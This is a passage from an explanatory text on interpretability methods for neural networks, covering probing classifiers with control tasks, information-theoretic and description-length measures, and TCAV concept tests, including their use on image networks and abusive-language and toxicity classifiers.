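With all the labels, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. Zhang and Bowman suspected that its activations still identify a word and its neighbours, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations go with which tag. The bottom row fits this explanation, because memorising needs many examples. They also tested it directly by training probes to name a neighbouring word from an activation. The untrained networks did better at this than every trained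 one, so the trained networks' lead in tagging cannot come from a better record of the surrounding words and must reflect something they learned about grammar.

Belinkov and colleagues found that a translation network's first layer is better for tagging than its second. Zhang and Bowman found the same difference in an untrained LSTM, where the first layer scored 93.7% and the second 90.5%. At least part of the pattern seems to come from the architecture, so a comparison of layers needs an untrained copy of the network, just as a claim about learning does.

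### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They replaced the real labels, such as parts of speech, with random ones and kept the network the same, whereas an untrained baseline changes the network and keeps the task.

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
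2. Relabel the whole corpus, so that each occurrence of a word carries the tag drawn for it.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

If each word is assigned a tag at random and "run" gets the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective both in "a long run" and in "they run". Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorize that word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training, which limits its accuracy. If 95% of the test words occurred in training and one guess in ten is correct, the best possible accuracy is 95% plus a tenth of the remaining 5%, or 95.5%.

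The idea also works for links between words. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

They then compared probes on the first layer of ELMo. The standard MLP in this table has one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
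| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the linear probe and the standard MLP are practically tied. But the MLP can learn almost any arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it made the MLP slightly less selective. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and almost quadrupled selectivity, so most probes in use were evidently much bigger than necessary. For parts of speech, training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also improved selectivity.

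The choice of probe is harder for links between words. A bilinear probe found the right head for 89.0% of words and scored 82.4% on the control task. An MLP found the right head for 92.3% of words but scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. Still, its gain of more than three points on the real task is too large to ignore. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer an MLP for this task, since a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax.

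Selectivity shows what a probe can memorise, which may differ from what it did on the real task. For evidence of what probes did there, Hewitt and Liang looked at their mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang offer the plausible hypothesis that the MLP detected the plural-looking ending and the name separately and combined them into a distinction that ELMo itself does not make.

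The control task also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. With a linear probe, the first layer is more accurate, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second is more selective, at 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily read the word's identity from it and use that as a clue to the part of speech. The second layer is also much more selective than an untrained LSTM, which scored 20.6 points, although the untrained network was almost as accurate, at 96.3%.

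This doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer scores 0.6 points lower than the first on the real task and 6.0 points lower on the control task, so its selectivity is higher only because it is harder to memorise from. The reversal also doesn't always occur. When a bilinear probe predicts links between words, the first layer has higher accuracy and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

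TCAV has its own version of this check, in which the researcher trains CAVs on randomly chosen examples.

### The case for the strongest probe

Hewitt and Liang's advice favours modest probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, came to the opposite conclusion by asking what probing is supposed to measure. Their answer is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

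I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state a word's tag when nothing else is known, and H(T | R) is the number still needed once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an estimate. If the probe assigns probability q to the correct tag, stating that tag costs −log₂ q bits, and the average cost over many words is the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R). Even an ideal probe cannot push this below H(T | R), so

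I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits, and their probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe would have given a lower figure for the same activations. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe available, and there is no difference between a probe that extracts the property and one that has learned the task.

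According to a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a sentence S can add information about T that the sentence lacked. If BERT gives every sentence a different set of vectors, which is almost certain, one could in principle recover each sentence from its vectors, so no information is lost. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text. The same is true of an untrained network that gives every sentence different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in these activations is "nonsensical", because the answer is known before the experiment.

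They also object to control tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the control task lacks the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. A lookup table with no trained weights would solve the control task as well as anything could. People have to memorise words to know a language, so it seems odd to penalise a probe for memorising.

Their alternative is a control function, which alters the activations instead of the labels. It replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, such as its fastText embedding, a static vector. The gain is the information lost in the exchange:

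G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In practice, researchers train a probe on each kind of vector and subtract one probe's cross-entropy from the other's. For English parts of speech, this gives 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). Multilingual BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested. For the grammatical relation between two linked words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

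In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, which the theorem rules out. This happened because real probes learn from limited data, and learning from BERT's activations was harder. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because the theorem concerns perfect probes, which nobody has. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and take it as a sign that probing should aim to measure how easy the information is to extract.

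### What the two controls have in common

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same mathematics. A probe's cross-entropy splits into three parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p. Since H(T) does not depend on the probe or the network, a low cross-entropy can result from informative activations or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two possibilities.

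Zhu and Rudzicz then compared the two controls, measuring both in cross-entropy. Each control estimates information by subtracting one probe's loss from another's, and each is off by nearly the same amount, which is the difference between the probe's fitting error on the real task and on the control. If the probe fits both about equally well, this difference is close to zero. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels don't quite meet this assumption, because they can be predicted from any activation that reveals the word. This dependence adds a term to the estimate, but the term is the same for every probe trained on the same activations, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

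Belinkov's review accepts that the two controls are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but the practical evidence is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each control. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one control gives similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are low, which suggests that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy matters about as much as the choice of control, and that researchers may well choose different probes depending on the score they use.

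### Ease of extraction and description length

If the raw text already contains all the information, a probing result has to be about how that information is represented, as in Alain and Bengio's lion example. But calling information "easy to extract" means nothing until someone specifies what the extraction requires. Counting the probe's layers is not enough, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is large enough. To make a definite claim, a researcher has to state the kind of probe, its size and the number of labelled examples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

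*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number. In its example, Alice has activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the bits needed for the labels, but Bob needs the same probe to decode them, so the total also includes the bits needed to communicate the probe.

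In their online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first small block of labels at full price, and then both of them train the same probe on that block. She uses its predictions to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_{i+1})

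Here p_i is the probability given to the correct labels of the next block by the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

For example, 16 words with four possible tags might be split into blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Without a probe, encoding each tag takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 32 bits in total. A probe that learns the real tags quickly might give the correct tag a probability of 0.5 after four examples and 0.8 after eight. With random control labels, it might learn nothing from the first four examples and reach 0.5 after eight.

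| Block | Cost of real tags | Cost of control labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–4, no probe yet | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Words 5–8 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Words 9–16 | 8 × 0.32 = 2.6 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Total bits | 14.6 | 24 |

Even if both probes eventually reached the same accuracy, the real tags would have the shorter code, because the probe discovered their pattern sooner.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks using an MLP with two hidden layers. The training set has 950,028 words and 45 tags, so sending the tags without a probe takes 950,028 × log₂ 45 bits, or about 5,095 kilobits of 1,024 bits each.

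| ELMo activations | Accuracy: real / control | Kilobits: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the first layer, the probe compresses the real tags 53-fold and the random control labels only about tenfold. Because word vectors identify the word directly, a probe trained on them is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the code for the random labels is still almost twice as long.

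Description lengths were also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, while the description length was always shorter for the real tags. Changing the random seed could reverse which of the first two layers had the higher accuracy, but their description lengths stayed clearly different.

A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. Researchers therefore don't have to search by hand for a small enough probe. When the probe was trained on the model's first layer, its two hidden layers began with 1,000 units each and shrank to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels.

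Description length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On a different collection of texts, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. For parts of speech, probes on the first layer were 97.8% accurate for ELMo and 95.7% for the random version, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

The method does not settle which of ELMo's layers is better, though. The real tags have a shorter code on the first layer, whereas selectivity ranks the second layer higher. But subtracting the length for the real tags from the length for the control labels, much as selectivity does with accuracy, puts the second layer ahead again, by 602 kilobits to 419. The ranking therefore depends on whether a layer should get credit for making labels harder to memorise. Description lengths also depend on the kind of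 probe and the size of the dataset, so they are comparable only when both are the same.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show in *Pareto Probing* that pursuing either accuracy or simplicity alone causes problems. Researchers learn little about the activations from the most accurate probe, for the reasons given in the earlier information-theoretic paper. Preferring the simplest probes also gives a strange result, because the best input for tagging is then a one-hot vector, which encodes only the word's identity. A very simple probe can't use much more than that identity, which a one-hot vector presents as clearly as possible.

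*Pareto Probing* proposes training many probes on the same activations and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form the frontier. Researchers can compare two kinds of activation by their frontiers or by the area under each frontier, which the paper calls the Pareto hypervolume.

*Pareto Probing* tries several measures of a probe's complexity. For linear probes, one is the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe can use. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which also reflects how large the weights are. For MLPs, the researcher shuffles the labels across all the words in the training set and measures how many the probe can memorise. The shuffled labels have no pattern and the score comes from the training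 data, whereas a control task gives every occurrence of a word the same label and scores the probe on held-out text. These measures can disagree, and the paper calls measuring complexity an open problem.

In part-of-speech tagging for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes on both fastText and one-hot vectors were more accurate than those on multilingual BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. This is better explained by the task being too easy than by BERT encoding less grammar. Looking up each word's usual tag gives 86% accuracy in English, and a similar lookup gives 68% for the relation between two linked words.

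To address this, the paper uses a harder task, finding every word's head with a parser that cannot process context itself. On this task, the English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. fastText stayed slightly ahead only in Marathi, which had by far the smallest dataset in the earlier study of eleven languages. The choice of task thus made more difference than any refinement of the probe. The task also mattered in Zhang and Bowman's results, where the lead of trained over untrained networks grew from about three points to about eight when the tagging task had 1,327 grammatical categories instead of 45.

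### Methods without a separate probe

Some researchers avoid the debate by not training a classifier. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) recommends "indicator tasks", which measure similarities between vectors directly. One of its experiments used BERT's vectors for words with a gender association, such as "captain" and "lipstick". A linear probe distinguished masculine from feminine words with 99.95% accuracy. After a procedure designed to erase this information, the probe's accuracy was 48.7%, no better than guessing. But words with the same association were still close together. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

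The choice between a simple and a complex probe depends partly on whether a study claims that a property is present or absent. If a linear probe succeeds on new data and beats its baselines, the result is informative because such a simple probe can do little by itself. If it fails, the property may still be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate. A study that claims a property is absent therefore needs a complex probe or several different tests.

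Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used the language model itself as the classifier. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question, and took its prediction for the next token as the answer, with one special token for each tag. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix, a series of 200 artificial token vectors placed before the text. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

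| Method | Part of speech, trained GPT-2 | Part of speech, random GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Prompting scored 12.58% on the random network, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. By that standard it is the most selective of the three methods. But it scored 74.48% on the control task with the trained GPT-2, which makes it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's standard.

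Li and colleagues blame the control task. Hewitt and Liang had reasoned that only the probe can learn random labels. If so, control accuracy should not depend much on the network, but it fell for all three methods when the network's weights were random, and it collapsed for prompting. The trained GPT-2 evidently makes words easier to identify and associate with labels, so control accuracy reflects the activations as well as the probe. The differences between ELMo's layers had already shown the same dependence.

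The objection is sound, but control tasks can still show which of two probes memorises more from the same activations. Selectivity is much harder to interpret when the activations differ. Prompting is also an unusual kind of probe, because the prefix changes the activations of every token after it. It tests what a short learned input can make the model do, which may be more than a classifier could read from GPT-2's ordinary activations.

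The random-network baseline also varies between studies. Zhang and Bowman's MLP scored 93.8% on an untrained LSTM, about twice what Li and colleagues' MLP scored on an untrained GPT-2. The networks differ, and Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data, so a baseline from one study cannot be used for another.

### Controls in a recent study

Aduah and Meyer applied both kinds of control in their 2025 study of multilingual models and African languages. For parts of speech, they built a control task following Hewitt and Liang. In five of the six languages, selectivity was positive at every layer of every model, meaning that the probes did better on real tags than on arbitrary ones. In Igbo, probes on some layers did no better on the real tags.

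Aduah and Meyer could not use control tasks for news topics or names. A news topic belongs to a whole article, so there is no single word to give a random label, and names raise a similar problem because they often span several words. For names, Aduah and Meyer instead subtracted the score of a probe on the same model with random weights, and the trained models scored higher at every layer. For news topics, they used an untrained LSTM as the baseline. Most models scored well above it, but in Luganda some layers scored below it, and Aduah and Meyer could not explain why.

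Their finding that information about parts of speech is strongest in the middle to late layers rests on selectivity, the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. But early layers are closest to the input, where words are easiest to identify and random labels easiest to memorise. Part of the rise in selectivity across the layers may therefore come from falling control accuracy, as with ELMo's second layer. Readers need to see the two accuracies as separate curves to tell how much of the rise comes from better accuracy on the real task.

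## Running a TCAV test on images and on text

A TCAV test adds what a probe's accuracy leaves out, the response of the model's output.

### From example photographs to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier predicts "zebra". The procedure of Kim and colleagues has five steps.

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, here striped things, and a negative set, usually random photographs. Neither has to come from the model's training data.
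2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the model and store the activations. In many image networks a layer's activations form a grid, which the researcher flattens into one vector.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and divide its normal vector by its length. The result is the CAV, v.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate the derivative of the zebra score along v, called the conceptual sensitivity.
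5. Count the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. This share is the TCAV score.

The zebra score here is the logit, the number that the network computes for a class before applying softmax. If h_k is the part of the network that maps an activation at layer l to the logit of class k, the sensitivity of input x is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(f_l(x) + εv) − h_k(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f_l(x)) · v

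The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the logit changes with each entry of the activation. The software that trains networks computes gradients anyway, so this step needs no retraining. With X_k for the set of inputs that belong to class k,

TCAV score = |{x ∈ X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

For example, suppose activations have two entries and the classifier's weights are (3, 4). The weight vector has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra photographs might give these results.

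| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| D | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra photograph. A score near 0 means that it does so for almost none, and a score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

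The concept sets can be small. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts. This agrees with an earlier observation that pictures generated to activate a network's dumbbell neuron tended to include an arm holding the dumbbell. In two widely used image networks, they also found, as expected, that red mattered for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had not been trained on gender labels.

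A researcher can also probe the network by testing the classifier from the third step on held-out pictures and reporting its accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people was higher in layers closer to the output.

### The significance test

Any set of photographs yields a CAV, even one picked at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with the same concept examples and a fresh random negative set each time. This gives 500 TCAV scores. A two-sided t-test then checks whether their average differs from 0.5:

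t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here m is the average score, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs. The test is two-sided because a concept that lowers the class score is also of interest. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. Kim and colleagues correct for two hypotheses, which would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. An analyst who tries three concepts at nine layers runs 27 tests and needs a threshold of about 0.002. In the zebra study, the test excluded a layer where the concept "dotted" had a misleadingly high score.

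More recent work often uses fewer runs. *E-TCAV* (2026), a paper on making the method more efficient, trains 30 CAVs per concept and applies a two-sided t-test at 0.05. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, t is 4.5 with 500 runs, far beyond any usual threshold, but only 1.1 with 30. Papers should therefore always report the score alongside a significant result.

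A more serious problem is that a meaningless direction may not score 0.5 on average. Near the output, the model has little left to compute beyond a weighted sum, so the gradient is almost the same for every input. A step in any fixed direction then raises the logit for nearly all inputs or nearly none, so even a random direction scores close to 1 or 0.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by testing concepts on classes that seem unrelated to them (colours on aprons, and textures on great white sharks). The t-test found the concept significant at every layer they tried, a false positive rate of 100%. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels marking which pictures show the concept, trains a CAV on each shuffled set, and counts how many of these CAVs produce a score at least as far from neutral as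 the real one. Together with a different sensitivity score and a correction for multiple tests, this reduced the false positive rate to 0%.

A test that always gives a positive result is of little use for screening concepts. The permutation test alone does not fix this. With TCAV's original score, it still flagged texture for sharks in 60% of cases before correction, compared with 13% with the new score. The percentages come from five layers and a handful of concepts, and nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks.

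### Relative CAVs

Related concepts tend to have similar CAVs. A classifier that separates striped things from random photographs may learn a direction that partly represents patterned surfaces in general, so dots would also score high. Kim and colleagues deal with this by training the classifier on one concept against another, for example with stripes as the positive set and dotted and meshed textures as the negative set. Features that all the textures share no longer help the classifier, so the direction reflects what distinguishes stripes.

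A relative CAV only compares a concept with the chosen alternatives. If a network responds equally to every texture, stripes may get a relative score near 0.5 even though texture matters a great deal. When a researcher compares just two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity. The two scores then add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero), so 0.9 for "female" and 0.1 for "male" are a single finding.

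### What the sign leaves out

In the zebra example, the score would still be 0.75 if the sensitivities of photographs B and C were 0.001 instead of 0.2, or if that of D were −50. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude. A clear advantage of counting signs is that the result does not depend on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers. But counting signs also hides the size of the effect and makes the score unstable.

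Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV and of each sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Yet in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling. They attribute this to inputs with a sensitivity close to zero, where a slight change in the CAV can flip the sign. They warn that the same concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They advise splitting the random examples over many runs of modest size, since averaging s runs cuts the variance in proportion to 1/s.

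Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, challenge that advice. Suppose a concept raises the zebra logit for a photograph, and a CAV trained on all the available examples gets the sign right 84% of the time. Under their model, which assumes normally distributed noise, splitting the examples into four batches doubles the noise in each CAV and lowers its accuracy to 69%. The average over batches varies less but is closer to 0.5 than it should be.

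They propose to train one CAV on everything and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote(x) = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and τ(x) is the standard deviation that S(x) would have if the CAV were retrained on new examples. We can read each vote as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 0.4 for all four zebra photographs, the votes are 1.00, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.01, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.60. A flatter version of the curve gives the same average as the multi-run method, with about a third less variance.

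The two recommendations concern different scores, so they conflict less than they seem to. Researchers who count signs should average over runs, while those who use graded votes can train one CAV on all the examples. The graded score still doesn't measure how much a concept matters, because with enough examples τ becomes tiny and even a very small sensitivity, if precisely estimated, gets a vote close to 1.

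Pfau and colleagues measure the effect directly, with a step of finite length:

s(x) = p_k(f_l(x) + αv) − p_k(f_l(x))

Here p_k is the probability of class k, and α is the step length, which was 10 in the experiments. The gradient describes only the start of such a step. For example, if the class score changes by t − t² after a distance t, it rises at first but is 2 points below its starting value at t = 2.

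To compare the accuracy of TCAV's sensitivity and the finite step, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes in which cancerous tissue had artificially high contrast. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how each prediction changed. They report that at an early layer, the finite step ranked pairs of images correctly by this effect 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV's sensitivity and 50% for guessing. At three later layers, the finite step reached 83% to 91% and TCAV 68% to 70%. On pictures of clothes with swapped textures, the finite step reached only 64% and TCAV 53%.

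The finite step is therefore better for judging single inputs, which Kim and colleagues did not design TCAV to do. However, a long step can produce an activation that no real input produces. Pfau and colleagues suggest choosing α so that the probabilities change by 0.001 to 0.1, and their rankings stayed similar across very different step lengths.

### The original experiments

TCAV scores are hard to check because people rarely know what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues built a case in which they could find out. They wrote a caption into each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber. In one version of the training data, the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced it with a given probability, up to 100%. They trained four networks on data with different amounts of this noise.

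A network trained in this way could use the picture, the caption or both. Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to estimate which it used. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the picture. They then compared these accuracies with the TCAV scores of two concepts, one defined by pictures of the class and the other by captions on a background of shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks were accurate without captions, and the picture concept had a high score in all of them. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable.

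This is good evidence that the score can track how much a network relies on a concept. But the case is easy because a caption and a cucumber look nothing alike and occupy different parts of the picture. Stripes and savannah grass would be harder to tell apart.

They used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class score. Fifty online workers each looked at pictures with their maps and rated, on a ten-point scale, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Workers correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study shows that saliency maps are a poor way to tell people which concept matters more, but it doesn't show how well people would interpret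 TCAV.

The last case was a network that predicts the level of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4 by looking for particular signs in photographs of the retina. Kim and colleagues tested these signs as concepts. At level 4, the relevant signs scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also scored fairly high. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give that sign less weight. The score suggested a plausible cause of a known error, but confirming it would require changing the activations and checking whether the error goes away.

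### Abusive language

Texts can define a concept just as photographs can. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) used TCAV to find out why classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains insults or profanity, from implicit abuse, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". The classifiers were built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

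At first they trained a linear classifier to get each CAV, as in the original method. The choice of random texts affected the results so much that they could not reproduce them. They switched to averaging the activations of concept examples, without any negative set:

v = (1/n) Σ_j r_j

Each r_j is the activation of a special token that stands for the whole text. For each concept, the paper draws 1,000 random groups of five from 100 hand-picked examples and computes one CAV per group. It uses 2,000 random tweets as inputs instead of abusive ones, and reports that this choice made little difference. The table shows the average TCAV scores for the "abusive" class.

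| Classifier trained on | Random tweets | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit anti-Asian abuse | General hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Tweets from before the pandemic | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Pandemic tweets about East Asia | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The neutral value for these scores is 0, rather than 0.5 as it is for images, probably because a plain average contains whatever all tweets have in common. Most tweets are harmless, so a step towards the average tweet makes "abusive" less likely. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore compare each concept with the random tweets, and a score of 0 does not mean that the concept counts against abuse.

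The figure of 0.75 is an average across CAVs, with a standard deviation of 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.43 possible with this average. Most individual CAVs must therefore have scored near 0 or near 1, depending on the group of five examples used, so 0.75 does not mean that the score rose for three quarters of the inputs.

The pattern fits the classifiers' performance. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.69 on a dataset of mostly explicit anti-Asian abuse and 0.27 on a mostly implicit one, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. TCAV indicated this weakness on implicit abuse from 100 examples per concept, without a large labelled test set.

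Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the method to choose training data. They averaged each new text with two explicitly abusive ones and measured how far the TCAV score fell. A large fall suggests that the text is not explicit. Adding the 3,000 lowest-scoring texts from a pandemic dataset to the Wikipedia training data raised the F1 score on implicit abuse from 0.27 to 0.61. Adding the texts on which the classifier was least confident raised it to 0.54 at best, and adding all 16,000 texts raised it to 0.58. They chose how many texts to add by looking at the test results, so the figures for both selection methods are a little optimistic.

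### Sentiment in a toxicity classifier

Later that year, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, examined a public RoBERTa classifier trained on about 1.8 million online comments. Its labels include general toxicity and specific kinds such as insults and threats. Negative sentiment should make a toxic label more likely but not guarantee it, since "Muslims are grieving" is negative but not abusive. The researchers wanted to know whether the classifier uses sentiment the same way no matter who the sentence is about.

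The concept examples used the template "They are ___", filled with adjectives from a dictionary that rates words from very negative to very positive. Each of the five rating levels had 100 adjectives. A set of profanities and a set of random tweets served as controls. As before, each CAV was an average of activations. This test used 100 CAVs per concept, each computed from 50 examples, and 1,000 random tweets as inputs.

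| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral to very positive | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sexually explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Identity attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random tweets scored 0 for every label. So the classifier responds to negative sentiment for the two labels where one would expect it. Neutral adjectives also scored 0, which rules out that it is merely reacting to sentences of the form "They are".

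Nejadgholi and colleagues then checked the scores against the classifier's output by appending the concept sentences to random tweets. Very negative sentences raised the probability of the toxicity label by 0.22 on average, negative ones by 0.12, and neutral ones by 0.01. This order matches the table, which is reassuring because a step along an averaged activation is a rather abstract substitute for adding a sentence.

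The result was different for a mixture of very negative and very positive adjectives, which raised the probability by 0.11, almost as much as the negative adjectives alone, but had a TCAV score of only 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues consider this a strength because the score identifies concepts that the classifier has learned as a coherent whole. A simpler explanation is that opposite adjectives cancel out in the average. Either way, a score of zero does not show that the examples have no effect on the output.

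The main experiment replaced "They" with the names of seven groups. With neutral adjectives, the scores for toxicity and insult should have stayed at zero, but they were high for every group except women and disabled people. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, they remained high even with very positive adjectives, which suggests that adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation makes a toxic label more likely. For disabled people, by contrast, the classifier did not react even to negative adjectives. Only sentences about women showed the expected pattern for these two labels.

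Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to use sentiment but that group names affect its output more. Its developers had already trained it to reduce bias in its results, so fair results on a benchmark do not guarantee a fair process. The researchers recommend adding positive sentences about the over-flagged groups and very negative sentences about disabled people to the training data. They used only one sentence pattern and acknowledge that other ways of expressing sentiment might give different results.

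### What counts as the class when the output is text

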